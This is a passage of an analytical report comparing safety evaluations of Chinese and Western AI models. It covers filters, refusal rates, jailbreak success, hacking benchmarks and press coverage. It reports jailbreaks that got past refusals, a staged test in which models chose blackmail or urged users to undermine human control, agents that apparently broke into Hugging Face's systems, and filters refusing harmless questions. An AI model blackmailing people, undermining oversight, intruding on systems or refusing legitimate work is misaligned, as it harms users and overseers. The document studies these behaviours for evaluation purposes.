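Refusals can also hinder defenders. According to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026), the model-sharing site Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 after a commercial frontier model refused to help. The attacker was a group of OpenAI's own agents, which had broken into Hugging Face's systems. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change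 its tactics within a week, faster than a hospital can change its defences. Both could be right about different victims, because Hugging Face has engineers who can set up an open-weight model during an attack and few hospitals have such staff.

### Kimi K3 before its weights were public

UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, under different settings from the GLM-5.2 safeguard tests. Moonshot had not yet released the weights, so the institutes must have used a hosted copy. They say the hosting setup limited them to a selection of cyber tests. The American models ran with their system-level safeguards off.

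| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Strongest American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | Significantly higher |
| Flaws turned into full control of the target, of 41 | 0 | – | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models had completed it in six and seven. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so these rates overstate what the models could do against a well-protected company.

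The only finding about safeguards was that Kimi K3's did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. UK AISI and CAISI had turned off the American models' filters to reduce refusals and measure the models at full strength, so the test could not show whether those models would have refused. Kimi K3 attempted the tasks without such a change, which supports the view that it is easier to misuse for hacking than a closed American service. The test doesn't show how Kimi K3 compares with gpt-oss.

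UK AISI ran GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro without using the developers' own services, and it too found that safeguards barely interfered with its cyber tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes refused, mostly when asked to work out how a compiled program works, but the testers got past this by asking again. Repeated attempts help, as they do with jailbreaks, because a model that refuses half the time would refuse five times in a row in only about 3% of cases.

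### Kimi K3 with and without Moonshot's filter

*An Independent Safety Evaluation of Kimi K2.5*, published by Yong, Mahajan and colleagues in April 2026, looked at Kimi's behaviour beyond hacking. Its results may not apply to Kimi K3, since the Beijing test found that successive Kimi versions differed widely in how well they resisted jailbreaks.

*Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) is the audit most relevant to safeguard settings. It first tested Kimi K3 through Moonshot's own service, with the company's filter active and the model's reasoning mode on. It then tested the published weights on servers run by the hosting company Together, with no added filter and reasoning off.

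| Measure | Moonshot's service | Weights hosted by Together |
|---|---|---|
| Refused harmless questions | 70% | 4.0% |
| Refused harmful questions | 98% | 86.5% |
| Chose blackmail in a staged scenario | 4% | 22–26% |
| Tried to persuade users to undermine human control | 7% | 95% |

In the first two rows, the harmless questions are ones that sound dangerous. Moonshot's service refused 11.5 percentage points more of the harmful questions than the bare weights did, but also 66 points more of the harmless ones. Most refusals of harmless questions were empty answers, which suggests that a filter blocked the questions before the model could reply. The same filter blocked 93% of the questions on a standard test of biology knowledge.

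A tester using Moonshot's service would have found Kimi K3 so cautious that it was useless, while one who downloaded the weights would have found that it refuses most harmful questions and answers nearly everything else. Both findings are accurate, but only the second applies to someone running the model privately.

Agarwal changed the filter and the reasoning mode together, so the audit can't show how much each contributed to the lower two rows. He acknowledges this and treats the figures from Moonshot's service as a lower bound on bad behaviour. He also did the audit alone, and its appendix and main text give different figures for the harmless and harmful questions.

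American companies' filters caused similar problems. Anthropic's filters blocked 757 of the 1,273 biology questions that Agarwal sent to Claude Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI revoked his account key for prohibited biological use after he sent it biology questions and used one of its models to judge other answers.

Moonshot's filter may also explain why Kimi K2.6 refused 91% of the harmless biology prompts in *RefusalBench*, more than any other model, while GLM-5 refused none. By contrast, when CAISI ran the weights itself, GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive biology questions than the other Chinese models. The two tests used different GLM models and different questions. But if *RefusalBench* tested Kimi through Moonshot's own service, the refusals probably came from the filter.

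### DeepSeek V4 Pro and the missing comparison

CAISI's May 2026 assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro did not cover safeguards. The main test of them came ten days later in FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026). In that test, the model refused every request about terrorism, cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons when asked plainly.

DeepSeek V4 complied 98% to 100% of the time in every subject under three kinds of jailbreak. The attacks took about 15, 45 and 150 minutes of work. The quickest had already been published for the previous model, DeepSeek V3.2, and worked unchanged, so DeepSeek had failed to fix a publicly known weakness. The jailbroken model's answers were nearly as capable as its answers without a jailbreak.

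The researchers used DeepSeek's official service, so these results include whatever protection DeepSeek applies there. DeepSeek can't object that the test left out its filters.

The test had no comparison model, however, so it can't show that DeepSeek V4 Pro is worse than gpt-oss, Mistral or even Claude. Attack success rates of 98% to 100% also barely distinguish one weak model from another. The number of minutes needed to find a jailbreak, which the researchers already record, would be a more useful measure. Having the same team spend the same amount of time on gpt-oss would allow a direct comparison.

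Agarwal's audit, which used DeepSeek V4 Pro as a control, shows that results depend heavily on the attack. He gave four models the same 313 forbidden requests and graded how harmful their answers were, from 0 (safest) to 1.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.032 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.048 |
| GPT-4o | 0.053 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.203 |

DeepSeek did best in this test and Claude worst, the reverse of what most other tests find. Agarwal does not explain Claude's score. DeepSeek's result fits FAR.AI's finding that DeepSeek V4 Pro refuses requests that take a familiar form, but it doesn't show that the model is hard to jailbreak.

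### Moonshot's change to its training data

In October 2026 Moonshot tried a safeguard that remains in place after a model is downloaded. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company had reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, its most capable open-weight model. It did this by removing cyberattack material from the training data before releasing the weights, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The model's score on one hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for the previous model.

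By Moonshot's own figures, the removal roughly doubled the model's failure rate on the test, from 9.5% to 19%. It erased only about a sixth of Kimi K3.1 Pro's 57.5-point improvement over Kimi K3, so the newer model is still far better at hacking.

Attackers can undo refusal training, but if a model never learned the harmful material, they would have to teach it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues argue in *Deep Ignorance* that filtering training data therefore makes safeguards harder to tamper with. Hacking is hard to filter out, though, because a model that learns to write good software also learns much of what it needs to break it. This may be why the score fell so little.

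Moonshot's change would not show up in most safety comparisons. An attack success rate counts a weak answer and an expert one as the same safety failure, and CAISI's agent test counted refusals. A model that tries every task but fails more of them scores no better on either measure.

Z.ai had made nearly the opposite choice about hacking two months earlier. Axios reports that it trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise hacking tasks in controlled environments, and planned to give selected security partners access first. Fasano and colleagues found that model's safeguards easy to bypass, but also noted that its abilities could help defenders. Such different choices by two Chinese developers within about ten weeks are hard to fit into a single judgement about "Chinese models".

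### Comparisons that separate country from openness

Four kinds of comparison would help to separate the effect of country from the effect of openness or filters. Some of them exist in part:

| Comparison | What it isolates | Closest example |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese and Western open weights, no filters on either | Safety training | Maple and colleagues; *RefusalBench* |
| Chinese open weights and American closed models with filters off | Safety training in the strongest models | None published, though CAISI had the models |
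| Chinese and American services, both with filters on | The products as sold | Agarwal |
| One model with and without its developer's filter | The filter | Agarwal; DeepSeek on R1 |

Superagent's comparison, which Yucesoy and Erdogan published for Ubicloud, also belongs in the first row because it found Nvidia's Nemotron and Kimi K2.6 about equally weak under adaptive attack. None of these tests included GLM-5.2, but *K2-Horizon* compared it with a non-Chinese open-weight model, and GLM-5.2 did better.

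*RefusalBench* covers the widest set of models, with seven Chinese, four Western open-weight and eleven American closed ones. The table shows some of its results. The leaderboard does not list the rate for dangerous prompts, but it can be calculated from the other figures.

| Model | Type | Refused, harmless | Refused, dual-use | Refused, dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | American, closed | 58% | 88% | 100% |
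| Claude Opus 4.8 | American, closed | 57% | 100% | 100% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | American, open-weight | 0% | 18% | 93% |
| GLM-5 | Chinese, open-weight | 0% | 9% | 73% |
| DeepSeek R1 | Chinese, open-weight | 0% | 0% | 14% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Chinese, open-weight | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | American, open-weight | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Mistral Large 3 | French, open-weight | 0% | 1% | 1% |

GLM-5 refused 27 points fewer of the dangerous prompts than GPT-5.5. That gap splits into an openness part and a remainder, as in the earlier examples, but the split depends on which Western open-weight model stands in the middle:

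(GPT-5.5 − GLM-5) = (GPT-5.5 − Western open) + (Western open − GLM-5)

With Nemotron: 27 = 7 + 20

With Mistral: 27 = 99 − 72

Most of the gap remains when GLM-5 is compared with Nemotron, and GLM-5 looks much less cautious, though it looks much more cautious than Mistral. On average, the seven Chinese models refused about 55% of the dangerous prompts and the four Western open-weight models refused 46%. The Western average isn't representative of any of the four, because the two Nvidia models refused near 90% while Llama and Mistral refused 1%.

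The leaderboard uses plain biology prompts with no jailbreaks, and its managers labelled Llama as an older control. They replaced two of the three judges before scoring Nemotron 3 Ultra and Claude Opus 4.8, so small differences between those models and the others may come from the change of judges. A gap between 1% and 73% is too large to come from that change.

The leaderboard ranks models by a single score, the difference between two refusal rates:

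J = (dangerous prompts refused) − (harmless prompts refused)

GLM-5 scores 0.73, higher than the four American models that CAISI used as references for GLM-5.2, which score from 0.23 to 0.67. Nemotron 3 Ultra scores 0.93. The formula counts wrongly refusing a student the same as wrongly helping a terrorist, and many people would not accept that for biological weapons. It is a sensible measure for a company choosing a model for ordinary laboratory work.

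Agarwal's blackmail scenario comes closest to comparing services with their filters on, though it tests how a model behaves under pressure, not how easily people can misuse it. Kimi K3, accessed through Moonshot's service, chose blackmail 4% of the time, compared with 13% for GPT-4o and 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which Agarwal accessed through OpenRouter, chose it 98% of the time.

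## How the press reported the results

The claim about reporting is that journalists and officials describe the same result more harshly when the model is Chinese. Press coverage of three results allows a rough check: Cisco's January 2025 test of DeepSeek R1, CAISI's September 2025 report on DeepSeek, and Cisco's November 2025 paper on eight open-weight models, in which the French model Mistral Large 2 did worst. If editors just put the worst performer in the headline, November's coverage of Mistral should have resembled January's coverage of DeepSeek.

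The 25 articles on these results are a small, hand-picked sample, mostly from English-language technology and trade sites, so the counts below don't describe the press in general. A proper study would collect all the coverage of many tests, hide the models' names and have readers rate the wording.

### The January 2025 test of R1

All nine articles on the R1 test have DeepSeek in the headline, and several of the headlines are harsh, including Gizmodo's *DeepSeek Gets an ‘F’ in Safety From Researchers*, TechRadar's *DeepSeek ‘incredibly vulnerable’ to attacks, research claims* and, on Futurism, Tangermann's *DeepSeek Failed Every Single Security Test, Researchers Found*. No headline mentions Llama, although it complied with 96% of requests, compared with 100% for R1.

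Only two headlines mention China. Fortune's headline begins *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts* and goes on to call DeepSeek a "Chinese AI startup" (Dyos, 2025). Techzine, a Dutch site, wrote in its headline that DeepSeek is unsafe and that this has nothing to do with China.

The articles are fairer than their headlines. Five of the nine give Llama's 96% rate, and some describe it in much the same terms as R1's result. Tangermann wrote that Llama "flunked almost as badly", and TechRadar called its rate "equally alarming". ITPro's *DeepSeek R1 has taken the world by storm* refers to "similarly severe frailties" in Llama and GPT-4o. Even Fisher (2025), whose CX Today article is titled *Cisco Researchers Shred DeepSeek*, wrote that R1 had not done considerably worse than those two models, and that ChatGPT had more than a million paying business users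 despite GPT-4o's 86% rate.

Two articles left out the Western models that did badly. Dyos compared R1 only with o1-preview (26%), a gap of 74 points, and omitted Llama, which was four points from R1. Capacity Media added Claude's 36% in its text, so its readers saw the two best American results and none of the others.

| Article | China in the headline | Worst Western result in the text | Cisco's commercial interest |
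|---|---|---|---|
| Dyos, Fortune | Yes | Missing | Not mentioned |
| Capacity Media | No | Missing | Not mentioned |
| SecurityWeek | No | 96%, without Llama's name | Notes that Cisco bought an AI security firm |
| Fisher, CX Today | No | Llama named, figure only in a chart | Not mentioned |
| TechRadar | No | Llama, 96% | Not mentioned |
| ITPro | No | Llama, 96% | Not mentioned |
| Tangermann, Futurism | No | Llama, 96% | Not mentioned |
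| Gizmodo | No | Llama, 96% | Not mentioned |
| Techzine | Yes, to deny that it matters | Llama, 96% | Not mentioned |

None of the nine explained that Cisco sells protection against the attacks it was testing. Reporters could have learned this from Cisco's post, which recommends third-party guardrails and twice mentions the company's AI Defense product.

Some of the reported figures are wrong. TechRadar attributed GPT-4o's 86% to "GPT 1.5 Pro", which doesn't exist and is probably a blend of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. ITPro gave Claude's rate as 26% instead of 36%, and may have used the rate for requests outside cybercrime by mistake. The same article reported that attacks on Claude worked 87.5% of the time for cybercrime and about 26% for everything else. Those figures fit 7 successes in 8 cybercrime requests and 11 in the other 42, or 18 in 50 (36%) overall.

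Techzine wrote that only Llama came close to R1 and that OpenAI's chatbots had robust guardrails, but it overlooked GPT-4o. Like ITPro's error, this made an American closed model look safer than it was. Fisher made a different mistake, suggesting that R1 might leave employee and customer data unprotected. Cisco had tested whether the model would give harmful answers, which is little evidence about data leaks.

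Press reports were sometimes more careful than the research they covered. Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's low-cost training methods had damaged its safeguards, but ITPro cautioned that no direct evidence linked the two.

### CAISI's September 2025 report

The political framing of the CAISI report began in the official announcement. CAISI put "Shortcomings and Risks" in the title of its release, in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the work as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI". Five of eight headlines kept the idea of a contest between countries by setting DeepSeek or Chinese models against American ones, including Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. Two of the other three are BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China’s DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky* and MLex's *DeepSeek models bring security, censorship risks, US CAISI analysis finds*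 (2025).

The headline of GovConExec's *NIST Review*, which continues "Chinese AI Models Lag US in Security and Performance", went furthest beyond the evidence, because CAISI had tested only one Chinese developer. The article's first sentence makes that clear, but someone who read only the headline would think that Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai had failed too. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* (2025) also goes on to mention "Chinese models".

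| Article | China in the headline | American jailbreak rate | Political interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axios | No | Missing | Congressional hawks could use the report |
| TechRepublic | No | 5–12% | Trump's plan requires tests of Chinese AI |
| GovConExec | Yes, without DeepSeek | 8% | Lutnick credits Trump's plan |
| MeriTalk | No | Missing | The administration ordered the test |
| Tom's Hardware | Yes | Missing | Lutnick thanks Trump |

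None of these articles reports which American model did worst, or how gpt-oss did on its own. Reporters who worked from the release could not have known, because it gives only the 8% average. The release's own heading also generalises the jailbreak result to "U.S. models", although the sentence below it compares DeepSeek with "U.S. reference models". GovConExec then wrote "American models".

All five articles gave readers some idea of the politics behind the test, whereas the R1 coverage didn't mention Cisco's business. One likely reason is that the release opened with the politics. Reporters quoted those opening lines with little challenge, and four of the five articles repeated Lutnick's warning against relying on foreign AI.

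MeriTalk included caveats that are missing from the release. CAISI had called its results preliminary, acknowledged "methodological limitations" and said that including a model was not a claim that it was better than any other. These caveats are much more cautious than Lutnick's claim that American AI "dominates". Tom's Hardware noted that DeepSeek had already released a newer model and that other benchmarks might give different results. TechRepublic ended by describing a version of R1 that Huawei and Zhejiang University had retrained to resist jailbreaks.

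The errors here favoured both sides. CAISI found that an American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. MeriTalk turned this into DeepSeek costing 35% more, but the correct figure is higher:

1 ÷ (1 − 0.35) ≈ 1.54, or 54% more

That error made DeepSeek look better. Tom's Hardware made DeepSeek look worse by writing that the American companies had won every test, when the release says "almost every benchmark".

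Hartford complained that the report set off an online panic, including claims that DeepSeek's weights were compromised or that China was spying through them. None of the five articles makes those claims. He also argued that Americans would call it protectionism if a Chinese government report treated Llama as a surveillance tool because it was easy to jailbreak. He is probably right about the reaction, but CAISI made no such claim about DeepSeek.

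### The November 2025 paper on eight open-weight models

None of the eight headlines on Cisco's eight-model paper mentions a country or any developer of the tested models. Several refer to open-weight models as a group, including Petri's *Cisco Warns of Major Vulnerabilities in Popular Open-Weight AI Models*, Hackread's *Cisco Report Warns of Major Security Gaps in Open-Weight AI Models* and Infosecurity Magazine's *Multi-Turn Attacks Expose Weaknesses in Open-Weight LLM Models*. IT Brew's *Cisco shows LLMs get worn down by ‘multi-turn’ prompt attacks* (2025) and Computer Weekly's *Popular LLMs dangerously vulnerable to iterative attacks, says Cisco* refer to language models in general, and Help Net Security's *How attackers use patience to push past AI guardrails* refers only to AI.

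Mistral's attack success rate in conversation, 92.78%, appears in most of the articles but in no headline under its own name. VentureBeat came closest. Its headline sets the 13% average for single messages beside Mistral's 92%, as if both figures described AI models as a whole. This makes the effect of conversation look larger than it was:

| Comparison | Single message | Conversation | Increase |
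|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all eight models | 13.11% | 64.21% | 4.9 times |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.97% | 92.78% | 4.2 times |
| VentureBeat's mixture | 13% | 92% | 7.1 times |

The mixture applied the worst model's score to all eight models, which was unfair to the other seven, three of them Chinese, and favorable to Mistral. Infosecurity Magazine similarly reported success rates above 90% against "most tested defenses", though only Mistral's model passed 90%. The magazine did not name any of the tested models.

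The next table covers the four articles that describe the paper in most detail.

| Article | Developers in the headline | Mistral's 92.78% in the text | Cisco's commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| VentureBeat | None | Yes | Notes that Cisco releases an open-weight model itself |
| Computer Weekly | None | Yes | Not mentioned |
| ITPro's *Some of the most popular open weight AI models show ‘profound susceptibility’* | None, but four Western companies in the subheading | Yes | Not mentioned |
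| Infosecurity Magazine | None | No | Not mentioned |

The subheading of ITPro's article is the clearest counterexample in this group to the reporting claim. It lists Meta, OpenAI, Google and Mistral as having serious flaws but leaves out all three Chinese developers. Neither the headline nor the subheading indicates that Cisco tested any Chinese models. The article's list of tested models also omits Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air.

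Reporters again said little about Cisco's business. IT Brew called the company "the vendor" and named AI Defense as its assessment tool, which at least hints at a commercial interest. Computer Weekly quoted the researchers' warning about going without "AI security solutions" but did not mention that Cisco sells them. Journalists therefore seem to have overlooked Cisco's interest whether they were covering a Chinese model or mostly Western ones.

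### Near-equal scores in the same test

The best evidence on the reporting claim comes from coverage of a Chinese and a Western model with nearly equal scores. In the November paper, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Meta's Llama 3.3 scored less than a point apart in conversation. Computer Weekly grouped them with Mistral as the three models of most concern, and Petri treated Meta and Alibaba alike. This coverage used the same words for the Chinese and the American model.

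Hackread reported Mistral's rate and then wrote that Qwen "wasn't far behind", although Llama had the second-highest rate. The choice of examples came from Cisco, whose researchers used the same two in a summary that VentureBeat quoted. VentureBeat also correctly reported that Alibaba's Qwen had the widest gap between its rates for single messages and for conversations, at 73.48 points to Mistral's 70.81. But the gap is an odd measure of danger, because a model can narrow it by failing more often on single messages.

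R1 and Llama 3.1 were the comparable pair in the January test, but the press treated them unevenly. Reporters who mentioned both usually judged them about equally bad, but DeepSeek was in nine headlines and Llama in none. ITPro covered both Cisco studies. Its January headline was about DeepSeek's "critical safety flaws", and its November headline was about open-weight models in general.

### Why DeepSeek made the headlines

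R1 was the biggest technology story of that week. *China's DeepSeek AI is full of misinformation* (Meyer, 2025), published in Fortune two days before Cisco's post, reported that DeepSeek had upset the markets and was the most popular app download in the United States. Cisco said it ran the test because the press had covered R1's abilities widely but its security hardly at all. It also put DeepSeek in the title of its post and grouped the other companies under "Other Frontier Reasoning Models". A finding about an old model makes a weak headline wherever the model comes from. Meta had released Llama 3.1 the previous July, and Mistral Large 2 was 16 months old when the eight-model paper came out.

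The eight-model paper, subtitled "Open Model Vulnerability Analysis", was also about a class of models, so a headline such as "Mistral fails security test" would have misdescribed it. The three sets of headlines mostly reflect what each tester chose to study. Much of the complaint therefore applies to the selection of models rather than to the press coverage.

A neutral rule can still give a Chinese newcomer worse publicity. Meyer describes how NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of information sources, asked DeepSeek's chatbot about topics in the news and found that it gave wrong answers or none 83% of the time. That put it tenth out of 11 chatbots, the rest of them Western. NewsGuard publishes a chatbot's score only when it first adds the chatbot to its comparison, and otherwise withholds the names because it regards misinformation as a problem of the whole industry. The public therefore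 learned that DeepSeek had come second to last, but not which Western chatbot had come last.

DeepSeek was named because it was new. The rule doesn't mention China, and a French or American newcomer would have been named too. The test measured misinformation, not misuse, but the same thing can happen with jailbreak tests.

Editors put DeepSeek in the headline because it was newsworthy, but that doesn't explain why Dyos and Capacity Media left Llama's result out of the text, since the figure was in the chart in Cisco's post. The writers may have been short of time or space, or may have followed Cisco's own text, which singled out o1 as the contrast. As a result, some readers compared a Chinese open-weight model only with the best American closed ones, without any warning from the writers.

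### Critical headlines about Western models

Other coverage didn't consistently give Chinese models bad headlines and Western models good ones. Three days after Cisco's post, Murphy and colleagues published a report with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in its title alongside DeepSeek. Another SecurityWeek article on jailbreaks had ChatGPT in the headline with DeepSeek and Qwen, although it reported that OpenAI had fixed two of the weaknesses that still affected DeepSeek.

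A Lawfare column criticised both xAI's Grok and DeepSeek in its title. It discussed research by the security company CrowdStrike, which had found that DeepSeek reacted badly to politically sensitive subjects such as Tibet. The column repeated CrowdStrike's caution that other language models may also have trigger words. Representative Darin LaHood was less careful, telling Politico that the same research showed the Chinese Communist Party would use any tool to undermine American security.

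Chinese models have also had good press. Kerravala's TechRepublic column reported that MiniMax had matched Claude in Holistic AI's tests, although in February 2025 Fisher had quoted Kerravala warning that DeepSeek's low price might prove expensive. In 2026 SiliconANGLE ran a headline about Hugging Face using GLM-5.2 to fight off an attacker. CAISI's tone has also changed. Its release on Kimi K2 Thinking has a neutral title, and its assessment of GLM-5.2 is favourable about the model's resistance to hijacking.

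The strongest support for the reporting claim is that some editors labeled DeepSeek's models as Chinese, while others reported the failures of American models as failures of AI in general. Help Net Security covered *Proprietary Problems*, Cisco's test of American closed models, under the headline *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*. "Collapse" is as harsh as anything in the R1 headlines, but the headline doesn't mention that the models are American. GovConExec, by contrast, had called three models from one developer, DeepSeek, "Chinese AI Models".
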